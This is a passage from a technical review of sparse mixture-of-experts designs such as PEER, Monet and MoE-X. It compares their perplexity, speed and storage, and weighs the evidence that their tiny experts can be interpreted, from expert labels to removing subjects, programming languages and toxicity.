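PEER also had the lowest perplexity on the three other datasets tested. However, at equal compute, the PEER layer had about twice as many parameters as the memory layer, because each expert has two vectors and each memory slot has one.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) matched the parameters more closely in *Memory Layers at Scale*. In their comparison, PEER did about as well as a basic memory layer and worse than their improved version, though all three generally beat an ordinary MoE of similar size at answering factual questions. Huang, Bao and colleagues (2025) also matched parameters and computation in *UltraMemV2*, and found a clear advantage for one-neuron experts over stored vectors. Unlike PEER's experts, though, theirs had no activation function $\sigma$. Replacing a stored vector with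 a neuron probably helps, but by less than the table suggests.

Adding experts helped even when the number active per token stayed at 128. Perplexity on C4 fell from 23.47 with 16,384 experts to 22.55 with 65,536, 21.47 with 262,144 and 20.64 with 1,048,576. Increasing the number of active experts from 32 up to 512 per token generally helped too, but with diminishing returns. The best number of heads rose with the number of active experts.

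A very large pool could also leave most of its experts idle. To prevent this, PEER applies batch normalization to the query, which rescales each entry to a standard mean and spread across a batch of tokens. To see how evenly the layer used its experts, Xu Owen He added up each expert's router weights over the C4 validation set, converted the totals to shares $z_i$ and computed

$$\text{unevenness} = \log N + \sum_i z_i \log z_i$$

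Unevenness is zero if all $N$ experts have equal shares. With a million experts, normalization lowered unevenness from 1.52 to 1.06 and perplexity from 20.73 to 20.64. An unevenness of 1.06 is what the layer would have if about 363,000 experts had equal shares and the rest had none. Without normalization, the equivalent number is about 229,000. A looser measure is the fraction of experts that ran at least once, which was 99.8 percent without normalization and 100 percent with it.

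### Storage, speed and later designs

Product keys let the layer search with little computation, but it still has to store every expert. At width 2,048, a million experts have $2 \times 2{,}048 \times 1{,}048{,}576$ weights, or about 4.3 billion per layer. Park and colleagues calculate that if every layer had this many experts, a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would need another 103 billion parameters for the experts alone. PEER's experiments changed only one layer, and Park and colleagues object that this leaves knowledge in the other layers inaccessible. Their model, Monet, saves memory by composing its experts from shared parts.

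PEER can also be slow, because its few active weights are scattered through a large memory and a graphics processor (GPU) spends most of its time fetching them. *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026) compared a PEER model with a new model that had the same total parameters and the same arithmetic per token. The new model, also called MoRE, uses experts of the usual form and reduces the computation needed for routing by compressing the token's vector to a few dozen numbers and scoring every expert against those. After a billion training tokens, the two had almost the same perplexity, 24.17 for PEER and 24.13 for MoRE, but PEER took 390 minutes to train and MoRE took 26. An ordinary MoE with 256 experts and about a sixth of the expert parameters reached 24.26 in 20 minutes. PEER's extra experts therefore improved perplexity very little here, though such a short run may understate the value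 of a large pool.

Much of the delay depends on software. *OmniMoE* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses "atomic experts" with the same one-neuron form as PEER's. It groups tokens routed to the same experts, so the GPU can load those weights once and reuse them. Processing 4,096 tokens took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 73 for PEER. OmniMoE's router scores the rows and columns of a grid of experts, much as product keys do. When Shi, Peng and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary router, the share of experts in use fell from 100 to 4 percent, despite a tuned load-balancing penalty. This agrees with Lample and colleagues' result for separate keys.

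OmniMoE also runs every token through a dense feed-forward network alongside the tiny experts, and this seems to help with reasoning. Among fine-tuned models with 1.7 billion active parameters, OmniMoE averaged 42.5 percent on a set of knowledge, reasoning and coding tests, compared with 32.3 percent for a dense model and 27.0 percent for PEER. Berges and colleagues likewise found that replacing more than about three feed-forward layers with memory made models worse. A dense network beside the experts makes interpretation harder, because its computation happens outside them.

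The largest of these models also keep a dense network in every block. Huang and colleagues, at ByteDance, trained models with up to 120 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion were active. Their design performed about as well as MoE models that run eight experts per token. It lagged in mathematics, code and reasoning after the first stage of training but caught up after further training on high-quality text. A model that retrieved 768 entries per layer from a pool of 60 billion parameters did better than one that retrieved 256 from a pool of 120 billion. Improving performance may therefore mean activating more units per token, which would give an analyst more to read.

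*Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) avoids searching among a million experts. Any ordinary expert is a sum of one-neuron experts, so a normal router can pick a few large experts, and the layer then keeps only their most strongly activated neurons.

### What do the tiny experts encode?

PEER's experiments measured perplexity and expert usage, neither of which depends on whether a person could name what an expert does. For example, a router that assigned tokens at random would use its experts very evenly. A later interpretability test on chess games included PEER.

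Having one neuron per expert simplifies the question because, with ReLU, an expert can only add a positive multiple of $v_i$, so its output always points in the same direction. The expert can still be polysemantic. For example, it might be active on both chess moves and river names, and make both "check" and "Germany" more likely as the next word. Other retrieved neurons could then cancel the wrong word in each context. As with larger experts, the router's choice alone is a poor guide to how active an expert is, so an analyst would have to measure $g_{h,i}\,\sigma(u_i \cdot x)$, the amount of $v_i$ that the expert adds.

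The large pool gives some reason for optimism. If a layer used its experts evenly, each would run on about one token in 8,192. A feature that appears on one token in 1,000 is more common than that, so an expert could specialize in it and still get its full share of tokens. But an expert for a feature that appears on one token in 100,000 would run at about a twelfth of the average rate, so perfectly even usage would force it to take on other features. PEER's usage is uneven enough to allow some rarely used specialists, though this doesn't show that they exist.

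In a later study of what such layers contain, Shi, Peng and colleagues colored the words of a passage on statistics according to whether the dense network or the atomic experts contributed more. The experts contributed more on factual and technical terms, and the dense network on function words and connectives. This suggests a division of labor between the two branches, but the coloring shows the experts only as a group, and a million polysemantic experts could produce the same pattern.

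*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a memory that the model fills while it reads. When the model had to recall a six-digit number hidden in a long text, most of the slots it retrieved held the correct next token. These slots are easy to interpret because there is a record of which token went into each, whereas no such record exists for an expert that forms gradually over billions of training tokens.

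The most informative evidence about learned slots comes from an attempt to edit them. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught 1,000 new facts, one at a time, to a language model with a million-slot memory layer. Updating every slot that the model used for a fact damaged its other abilities. They suggest that some of those slots serve general purposes, such as predicting syntax. They therefore ranked the slots by how specific they were to the new text:

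$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

Here $c(i)$ counts how often the model used slot $i$ on the new text, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches in which the model used the slot. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot used in all of them scores 0 because $\log 1 = 0$, however often the model used it on the new text. For a slot used in only nine, the second factor is $\log(1{,}001/10) \approx 4.6$.

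Lin and colleagues then updated only the 500 highest-ranked slots at each step. The model learned the facts, and its score on a separate question-answering test fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they retrained the whole model. Ranking the slots by $c(i)$ alone gave similar learning but more forgetting, so slots rarely used for other text seem to matter less for other knowledge. These slots are specialized, but not necessarily monosemantic. A slot could rank highly because it responds to a topic, a name or a turn of phrase. Hundreds of slots also changed for each fact, so the experiment does not tie any one slot to a single idea.

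## How does Monet build 262,144 experts per layer?

To avoid PEER's storage requirements, Park and colleagues extend the idea behind product keys from the keys to the experts themselves. Each layer of Monet stores two sets of 512 half-experts. Any half from one set can combine with any half from the other to form an expert, which gives $512^2 = 262{,}144$ experts.

No expert in Monet has its own weights, because each half of an expert is shared with 511 other experts. So it is much less obvious than with PEER that every expert could have a separate meaning.

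### Two ways to halve an expert

Horizontal decomposition cuts an expert between its input matrix $U$ and its output matrix $V$. The layer stores 512 input halves $U_i$ and 512 output halves $V_j$, and expert $(i, j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, a_i + c_j, \qquad a_i = \sigma(U_i x + b_i)$$

where $b_i$ and $c_j$ are constant offsets and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each input half has 16 neurons. The 512 experts that share $U_i$ all compute the same 16 neurons and differ only in what they write to the residual stream.

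Vertical decomposition cuts the expert lengthwise, so that each half has eight neurons and part of the output matrix. If $a_i$ now stands for the eight neurons of left half $i$ and $a'_j$ for those of right half $j$, then

$$E_{ij}(x) = \begin{bmatrix} V^{11}_i a_i + V^{12}_i a'_j + c_i \\ V^{21}_j a_i + V^{22}_j a'_j + c'_j \end{bmatrix}$$

The residual stream has 2,048 entries. The left half writes the first 1,024 (the upper line) and the right half writes the rest, but each half reads both groups of neurons.

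Both methods need the same storage. An expert with $m$ neurons, in a model whose residual stream has $d$ entries, has about $2md$ weights. Storing $N$ such experts separately takes $2mdN$ weights, or 17.2 billion per layer for $m = 16$, $d = 2{,}048$ and $N = 262{,}144$. Monet stores only $\sqrt{N}$ halves of each kind, which takes

$$2md\sqrt{N} = 2 \times 16 \times 2{,}048 \times 512 \approx 33.6 \text{ million}$$

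Quadrupling the number of experts therefore only doubles the number of weights.

Monet's layer has 8,192 neurons and 33.6 million weights, exactly as many weights as a dense feed-forward layer with the same number of neurons. Routing was expected to reduce superposition mainly because it lets a model have extra neurons, but Monet has none. Any gain in interpretability therefore has to come from the gates, which let only a few neurons affect each token.

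### Every half runs on every token

Monet's router has several heads, like PEER's. Head $h$ gives a gate $g_{hi}$ to each half in one set and a gate $g'_{hj}$ to each half in the other, and the gate of expert $(i, j)$ is their product. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{512} \sum_{j=1}^{512} g_{hi}\, g'_{hj}\, E_{ij}(x)$$

With eight heads, this sum has about 2.1 million terms. Most are zero, but different terms are zero for different tokens, which makes them awkward to skip on parallel hardware. Park and colleagues reorder the sum instead. For horizontal decomposition it becomes

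$$y = \sum_j V_j \left[ \sum_h g'_{hj} \left( \sum_i g_{hi}\, a_i \right) \right] + \sum_j c_j \sum_h g'_{hj}$$

The layer works from the innermost bracket outward:

1. Compute the neurons of all 512 input halves.
2. For each head, blend them into a single vector of 16 numbers, using the gates $g_{hi}$ as weights.
3. For each output half, add up the heads' blended vectors, using the gates $g'_{hj}$ as weights.
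4. Multiply each result by $V_j$, then add everything together with the offsets.

Suppose there is one head, each input half has a single neuron, and the offsets are zero. Two input halves have activations 2 and 1 and gates 0.6 and 0.4. Two output halves write vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ and have gates 0.7 and 0.3. Going through the four experts one by one gives

$$0.42 \cdot 2v_1 + 0.18 \cdot 2v_2 + 0.28 \cdot 1v_1 + 0.12 \cdot 1v_2 = 1.12\,v_1 + 0.48\,v_2$$

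The reordered version first computes the weighted sum of the activations, $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$, then multiplies it by 0.7 and 0.3. This gives the same result without computing any expert separately.

With this shortcut, steps 1 and 4 together take as much computation as an ordinary dense layer, because the layer computes all the halves and only then multiplies most of them by zero. Monet's routing therefore limits which experts affect the output but saves no computation. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 percent more arithmetic than a comparable dense model.

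It would need 29 percent more if every layer had its own router. To avoid this, Park and colleagues compute the gates once and reuse them for four consecutive layers, so a 24-layer model has six routing groups. Benchmark scores were almost the same either way, but sharing the gates complicates interpretation. The paper's "Expert 147,040" in group 5 is a gate that switches on four different networks, one in each of four layers. A label for that gate describes the tokens that activate it, but not necessarily what any of the four networks computes.

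### Thresholds and two added losses

Monet applies batch normalization to the scores and keeps every half above a fixed threshold. This avoids picking the top $k$ halves, which would require sorting the scores for every token and head and is slow on parallel hardware. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1.53 standard deviations above the mean keeps about 32 of 512 halves, though the number varies from token to token. The gates are exponential weights over the kept halves, and they add up to one within each set.

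Park and colleagues add two terms to the training loss. The uniformity loss penalizes the router for favoring some halves over others:

$$L_{\text{unif}} = -\frac{1}{2H\sqrt{N}} \sum_h \left( \sum_i \log \bar g_{hi} + \sum_j \log \bar g'_{hj} \right)$$

The bars mark averages over many tokens. The formula would be infinite for a single token because most gates are zero. The loss is lowest, at $\ln 512 \approx 6.24$, when all halves have the same average gate.

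The ambiguity loss pushes each head to concentrate on one half from each set:

$$L_{\text{amb}} = \frac{1}{2H} \sum_h \left[ \left(1 - \max_i g_{hi}\right) + \left(1 - \max_j g'_{hj}\right) \right]$$

Both terms have the same weight $\lambda$ in the total loss. Varying it in the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave these results, where the last column is the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with five worked examples in the prompt:

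| $\lambda$ | Uniformity loss | Ambiguity loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.433 | 0.611 | 0.505 |
| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 (chosen) | 6.280 | 0.497 | 0.510 |
| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.260 | 0.502 |

Accuracy barely changed, so the choice of $\lambda$ is based on small differences. The ablation also doesn't measure interpretability, even though the ambiguity loss is meant to make experts more distinct. At the chosen setting, a head's largest gate in each set averaged about 0.50. If the two largest gates vary independently, the top expert gets about $0.5 \times 0.5$, or a quarter, of the head's total weight. With $\lambda = 0.005$, it would get about 55 percent.

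Monet can use the halves evenly without using the experts evenly. If left half 1 always ran with right half 1, left half 2 with right half 2, and so on, the uniformity loss could be at its minimum while only 512 of the 262,144 experts ever ran. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, lists uneven routing and underused experts as risks of enlarging the pool of experts in this way. The survey applies this warning to Monet and similar architectures as a group and does not measure how many of Monet's experts are idle.

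### Performance after 100 billion tokens

Park and colleagues trained Monet at three sizes on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, along with dense models that use the Llama architecture. Average accuracy on the eight benchmarks was as follows:

| Model | Parameters | No examples in prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 770 million | 0.463 | 0.492 |
| Monet, horizontal | 850 million | 0.446 | 0.466 |
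| Monet, vertical | 850 million | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 0.484 | 0.518 |
| Monet, horizontal | 1.4 billion | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| Monet, vertical | 1.4 billion | 0.478 | 0.510 |
| Dense | 3.8 billion | 0.520 | 0.567 |
| Monet, horizontal | 4.1 billion | 0.503 | 0.535 |
| Monet, vertical | 4.1 billion | 0.511 | 0.550 |

The vertical version scored higher than the horizontal one at every size but lower than the dense model, even with slightly more parameters. The gap to the dense model is small, at 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, and shows no sign of shrinking as the models grow. The gap to an ordinary MoE model is probably larger. OLMoE, with 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion, scored 0.502 without examples after 100 billion tokens, compared with 0.478 for the 1.4-billion-parameter vertical Monet. This comparison is rough because the two models were trained on different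 data.

Park and colleagues contrast Monet's small loss with the larger loss that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cause in Gemma 2 2B, a dense model from Google. Gemma scored 0.571 without SAEs. It scored 0.473 when SAE reconstructions replaced its feed-forward outputs, and 0.337 when they replaced its residual stream. Guessing would score about 0.32.

This is a fair test of whether a model can run on the reconstructions alone, but analysts seldom need that. An analyst can read a model's activations by running the SAE alongside the model, which doesn't change the model's computation or accuracy. To edit the activations, the analyst can add the reconstruction error back, so that only the edited latents change anything. Reconstruction errors also compound if SAEs replace activations in many layers at once, as the size of the drop suggests they did here. Monet does have an advantage in that its experts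 account for everything its feed-forward layers do, with no error left over, but this helps interpretation only if people can understand the experts.

### How well do the labels fit?

The evidence about single experts consists of selected examples. Park and colleagues named these experts after their highest-scoring tokens, and some names fit very well. In the 4.1-billion-parameter model, the top tokens of the electromagnetism expert are nearly all pieces of "Maxwell" and "Einstein". In a version that Park and colleagues trained on code, one expert responds to strings across several programming languages.

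Other names fit less well. Of the ten tokens listed for the "Bay Areas" expert, seven are the word "Water" in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". An expert listed under biology seems to detect the letters "tort", since it responds to them in "tortoise", "tortured souls", "tortilla" and "Torture-Test Kit".

Park and colleagues also had the model describe its own experts. They averaged the embeddings of the tokens that activated an expert, put the result into a prompt in place of a word, and had a chat version of Monet complete a definition of that word. For an expert active on "cartilage", the definitions included a thin protective membrane and the outer layer of cells in animals, plants and fungi. These are loosely related to cartilage, but a reader could not guess the word from them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they only gave examples of this method and leave quantitative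 evaluation open. Yang and colleagues later scored a Monet model on chess games, a much narrower domain than text.

### Removing subjects

The removal experiments cover far more experts. Park and colleagues sorted the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, into 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if its average gate value on that subject's questions was at least twice as high as on any other subject's. About 32 percent of experts met this threshold, and they counted the rest as generalists. They then set the gates of one subject's experts to zero and ran the whole exam again.

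For comparison they tried similar removals in three other models. In the dense model they suppressed neurons, and in Gemma they suppressed SAE latents. No expert in OLMoE met the twofold rule, so they removed the ones that most often ranked first on a subject. Averaging their results over the 14 subjects gives these losses, in percentage points:

| Model | What they removed | Loss in the target subject | Loss in other subjects |
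|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Experts | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Dense | Neurons | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| OLMoE | Experts | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B with SAEs | SAE latents | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Expert removal was by far the most selective in Monet. Removing the history experts, which made up 7.5 percent of the total, lowered performance on the other subjects by only 0.2 points. Removing many experts therefore does little general damage to the model, so such damage does not explain the losses in the target subjects.

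The Gemma row is misleading, however, because it measures losses relative to the original model without SAEs, and inserting the SAEs caused nearly all of the loss. With the SAEs already in place, suppressing a subject's latents lowered the score in that subject by only about 0.3 points on average. Suppressing latents chosen this way therefore had almost no effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether SAE latents are entangled across subjects.

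Park and colleagues call the procedure unlearning, but Monet retained most of its knowledge. Its biology score fell from 40.5 to 35.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Its history score fell only from 39.3 to 37.2 percent, despite the large number of experts removed. Some other results are too noisy to interpret. Monet's mathematics score was already close to guessing, at 25.3 percent, so there was nothing to unlearn. Engineering has only 145 questions, so its fall of 4.1 points amounts to six questions.

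### Removing programming languages and toxicity

Programming languages gave much clearer results. Park and colleagues applied the same twofold rule to the Monet model trained on code. They measured the percentage of programming problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests:

| Language removed | Experts removed | Score before | Score after | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
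| Python | 3.6% | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 5.2% | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

Performance in Python, Lua and PHP almost disappeared when each language's experts were removed, with little effect on the other languages. The largest side effect came from removing the Java experts, which lowered Python performance by 5.3 points. JavaScript lost the least, even though it had by far the most experts.

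In one sample, the model without its Python experts was asked to complete a Python function that returns the length of a string, and it wrote a main function in the style of C. For another Python problem, it produced a shell script that starts a web server. The model may still be able to solve these problems but no longer keep to Python. That would explain why languages are easier to remove than school subjects, because a program's language affects almost every token, while a fact about biology may matter for only one or two.

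To reduce toxic output, Park and colleagues correlated each expert's gate with the toxicity of the text, as rated by a classifier, and removed every expert whose correlation exceeded a chosen threshold. They then generated 25 continuations for each of 1,200 difficult prompts. With no experts removed, 93 percent of the toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Removing 4.1 percent of experts lowered this to 77 percent and left average benchmark accuracy at 0.478. Removing 14.4 percent lowered it to 56 percent, and accuracy fell to 0.467. A second test, on hateful statements about social groups, showed a similar pattern.

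The experts that correlate with toxicity respond to both offensive and harmless language. One responds to "idiot" and another to "damn", with correlations of about 0.35. An expert for disease words, active on phrases like "prevent certain types of cancers", has a correlation of 0.34. A rule based on correlation would remove it along with the experts for insults, which supports Park and colleagues' description of their selection criteria as basic.

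### Can experts with shared parts have separate meanings?

The main objection to Monet is that its experts are not independent. One cause is the product gate. In the earlier example, the gates of the four experts were

| | Output half 1 (0.7) | Output half 2 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Input half 1 (0.6) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Input half 2 (0.4) | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The two diagonals of such a table always have the same product, here $0.42 \times 0.12 = 0.18 \times 0.28$. A head that uses experts $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ must therefore also run both $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, because if either of those had a gate of zero, so would $(1,1)$ or $(2,2)$. PEER's search has to return only one of the other two, and that expert has its own weights.

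With several heads, one can choose $(1,1)$ and another $(2,2)$, so a layer with eight heads can run any eight experts and no others if every head puts all its weight on one pair. The ambiguity loss encourages this concentration, but at the chosen setting the top expert has only about a quarter of a head's weight. An example in Park and colleagues' released code counts the experts whose gates, summed over the heads, exceed 0.01. On the phrase "City and County of San Francisco", the count ranges from 11 for "of" to 102 for "County". Many of those 102 experts probably run only because they share halves with others.

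Shared weights are a deeper problem. With horizontal decomposition, 512 experts share each set of 16 neurons. If those neurons respond only to chemistry, none of the 512 experts can compute anything from a feature of US states, and if they respond to both, they are polysemantic. An expert's routing can therefore be monosemantic even when its neurons are not. Vertical decomposition has a similar limit, because all 512 experts with left half $i$ have the same term $V^{11}_i a_i$ in their output.

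Sharing also makes the count of specialized experts hard to interpret. Suppose a left half and a right half each have an average gate 1.5 times as high in biology as in any other subject. If their gates vary independently within each subject, the pair's average gate is $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ times as high. The pair counts as a biology expert under the twofold rule, although neither half would on its own. OLMoE's experts get no such boost, which may partly explain why none of them qualified.

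A few strongly specialized halves could also account for many specialized experts. Each routing group has about 9,500 Python experts, which is roughly the number of pairs that contain at least one of 19 particular halves out of 1,024. Monet might therefore have a few dozen halves devoted to programming languages rather than tens of thousands of experts with separate roles. Comparing the damage from deleting whole halves with the damage from deleting pairs would help settle this, but the published experiments delete only pairs.

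The removal results are evidence against part of the objection. If shared parts mixed all knowledge together, deleting the Python experts could not have destroyed the model's Python ability while sparing five other languages. The results support treating groups of thousands of experts as meaningful units, but they don't test whether a single expert has a meaning distinct from its neighbors' in the grid.

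Dependence also limits what an analyst can do with one expert. Steering a model means turning up a chosen unit to change the model's behavior. Raising $g_{hi}$ and $g'_{hj}$ to strengthen expert $(i, j)$ also strengthens every other expert that shares one of those halves. The analyst can instead write out all 262,144 products and change just one, but the gates then no longer factor into two sets, so the fast reordered sum does not apply. Deleting a single expert also rules out the fast sum. A version of Monet in which each head chose exactly one pair would avoid the problem, because the analyst could swap one pair for another.

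### Later work with separate experts

*Interpretable by Construction*, a status report, describes models that build on PEER and Monet and go back to experts with their own weights. A router first chooses among pools of tiny experts, then picks experts within them. Without supervision, the pools specialized in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations. The report states that it has not shown single experts to be monosemantic, and that knowing which tokens activate an expert is different from knowing what the expert computes. All of the models have under a billion parameters.

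Even when experts have separate weights, a combination of them could have its own meaning, as a reader noted in a comment on the report. If two experts often run together, one alone could mean "dog", the other alone "cat", and both together "bird". Labels for the single experts would then miss "bird". The project's models run up to 12 experts per layer for each token, and Monet runs more, so many such combinations are possible.

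The project's author proposes checking whether pairs of experts run together more often than they would by chance. This test could raise false alarms, because monosemantic experts for related concepts, such as rivers and bridges, would also often run together. A more direct check would use the two experts' labels to predict what the model does when both run, then compare that prediction with the model's behavior.

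## Can an expert layer be read as one wide, sparse network?

In Monet and PEER, the units to interpret are the experts, which are tiny and very numerous. MoE-X, designed by Yang and colleagues, has only eight experts per layer, and each expert in its chess models has 2,048 neurons. Experts that large can hardly represent one concept each, so Yang and colleagues interpret single neurons instead, treating the neurons of all eight experts as one hidden layer.

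### Stacking the experts

Expert $j$ computes its neurons' activations, $z_j = \sigma(U_j x)$, and outputs $V_j z_j$. Its router weight $g_j$ is a single number, so it can move inside the product:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j V_j z_j = \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j (g_j z_j) = \begin{bmatrix} V_1 & \cdots & V_N \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} g_1 z_1 \\ \vdots \\ g_N z_N \end{bmatrix}$$

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary feed-forward layer, with one long vector of neurons and one output matrix. Experts that don't run have a weight of zero, so their blocks of the vector are zero. Liu, Dettmers and colleagues had already derived this identity in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network* (2023) to compare the efficiency of different sparse layers.

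Take a layer with four experts of two neurons each, in which experts 2 and 4 run:

| Expert | Router weight | Activations | Scaled activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | not computed | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2, 0 | 1.5, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | not computed | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2, 4 | 0.5, 1 |

Suppose the first neuron of expert 2 writes $(1, 0)$ and the two neurons of expert 4 write $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$. Expert 2 then outputs $(2, 0)$ and expert 4 outputs $(4, 4)$, and their weighted sum is $0.75\,(2, 0) + 0.25\,(4, 4) = (2.5, 1)$. In the stacked version, only three of the eight neurons are active, and their scaled outputs are added directly: $1.5\,(1, 0) + 0.5\,(0, 2) + 1\,(1, 0) = (2.5, 1)$.

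The identity is exact for any MoE layer of this form, so it can't by itself make one layer easier to interpret than another. A neuron's activation in a dense layer depends only on the token and the neuron's own input weights, but in the stacked layer it also depends on the router, which turns all 2,048 neurons of an expert on or off together.

Routing can help an analyst. A neuron that would respond to both chess moves and river names has only one meaning in practice if the router never sends river names to its expert. But routing also makes activations harder to compare, because an expert's router weight depends on the scores of the other experts that run. The same neuron could respond equally strongly to two tokens but contribute more to the layer's output for one of them.

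### Scoring neurons against a chessboard

Yang and colleagues trained language models on chess games to test whether neurons have clear meanings. Each model receives a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. It isn't given the board position, so it has to track the pieces to predict legal moves. Experimenters know where the pieces are, so they can check whether any neuron tracks them.

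Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, designed two scores for SAEs on this principle. Both use yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". There are 768 of these properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

Coverage measures how well the best single unit (a neuron or an SAE latent) detects each property. A unit counts as on if its activation exceeds some fraction $t$ of its maximum. Its precision is the share of positions with the unit on that have the property, and its recall is the share of positions with the property in which the unit is on. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. For a set of properties $G$,

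$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\text{unit } i \text{ at threshold } t;\ g)$$

Reconstruction measures how well all the units together recover the board. In 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues find the properties that are true at least 95 percent of the time when a given unit is on. In another 1,000 games, they predict that a piece is on a square whenever any unit linked to that property is on. They then compute the F1 score of the predicted board against the real one and average over positions.

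Suppose a neuron is on in only a fifth of the positions with a white knight on f3, but when it is on, the knight is there 96 percent of the time. Its F1 score is $2 \times 0.96 \times 0.2 / 1.16 \approx 0.33$, which is a poor coverage score. Yet five such neurons, each on in different positions, could together detect nearly every white knight on f3. Narrow but reliable neurons can therefore produce a high reconstruction score. So can neurons that detect whole formations, because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, a unit for a common configuration is reliable for several pieces at once. A high reconstruction score therefore does not mean that each neuron tracks one piece.

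The best SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on a chess model scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction. The best SAE for a model with random weights scored 0.11 and 0.01. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the correct answers, scored 0.98 on both, so the model contained much more information about the board than single latents captured.

### Wider and sparser layers

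Based on toy models, Yang and colleagues expected wide, sparse layers to be more interpretable because fewer features would have to share a neuron and features would interfere less. They first checked this on dense chess models with eight layers, measuring coverage in the sixth.

Widening either the residual stream or the feed-forward layer raised coverage, but widening only the feed-forward layer was more efficient. A model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53. An SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on a model with 2,048 neurons per layer, reached 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters.

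They then made the activations sparser, either by replacing the usual GELU activation function with ReLU or by keeping only the most active neurons. Coverage usually improved, especially in larger models, but the sparsest models did not always do best.

An MoE layer can be wide without computing every neuron. In MoE-X's chess models, the eight experts have 16,384 neurons in total, and the two experts that run have a combined 4,096.

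### Choosing the experts with the fewest active neurons

Yang and colleagues saw two problems with ordinary MoE layers. Nearly all the neurons inside a running expert are active, and the router is trained only for performance.

To address the first problem, MoE-X uses ReLU in its experts. ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input, while GELU outputs a small negative number for most of them. A version of MoE-X with GELU experts had about 4,091 nonzero neurons per token, out of the 4,096 it ran. A version with ReLU experts and an ordinary router had about 313.

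The second change is a router that picks the experts it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Counting them directly would require running every expert, so MoE-X estimates the count from the experts' weights. Neuron $m$ of an expert receives the input $h_m = \sum_i U_{mi} x_i$, and with ReLU it is active if $h_m > 0$. Yang and colleagues treat the weights that the expert's $D$ neurons give to entry $i$ of the token's vector as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so $h_m$ has

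$$\text{mean } \mu_h = \sum_i \mu_i x_i \quad \text{and variance } \sigma_h^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$$

The probability that a neuron is active is then $\Phi(\mu_h / \sigma_h)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The expected number of active neurons is

$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right) = \frac{D}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_h}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_h}\right)\right]$$

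The error function, erf, is the only part that varies between experts of the same size. The router therefore gives expert $j$ the score

$$s_j = -\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_h^{(j)}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_h^{(j)}}\right)$$

and runs the experts with the highest scores, weighting them exponentially as usual. For three experts with 2,048 neurons each, the scores might be:

| $\mu_h / \sigma_h$ | Expected active neurons | Score |
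|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 137 | 0.87 |
| −1.0 | 325 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 1,186 | −0.16 |

The first two experts run, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Two very sparse experts always get nearly equal weights because every score lies between −1 and 1.

MoE-X computes the means and variances once per batch, so routing a token takes little more computation than usual. In a test on 5,000 sentences, the router's scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the number of neurons that were actually active. The router has no weights of its own and computes its scores from the experts' input weights, so when training raises an expert's score, it also changes those weights to make the expert sparser. With ReLU experts, the new router cut the average number of active neurons from 313 to 166, about 1 percent of the layer.

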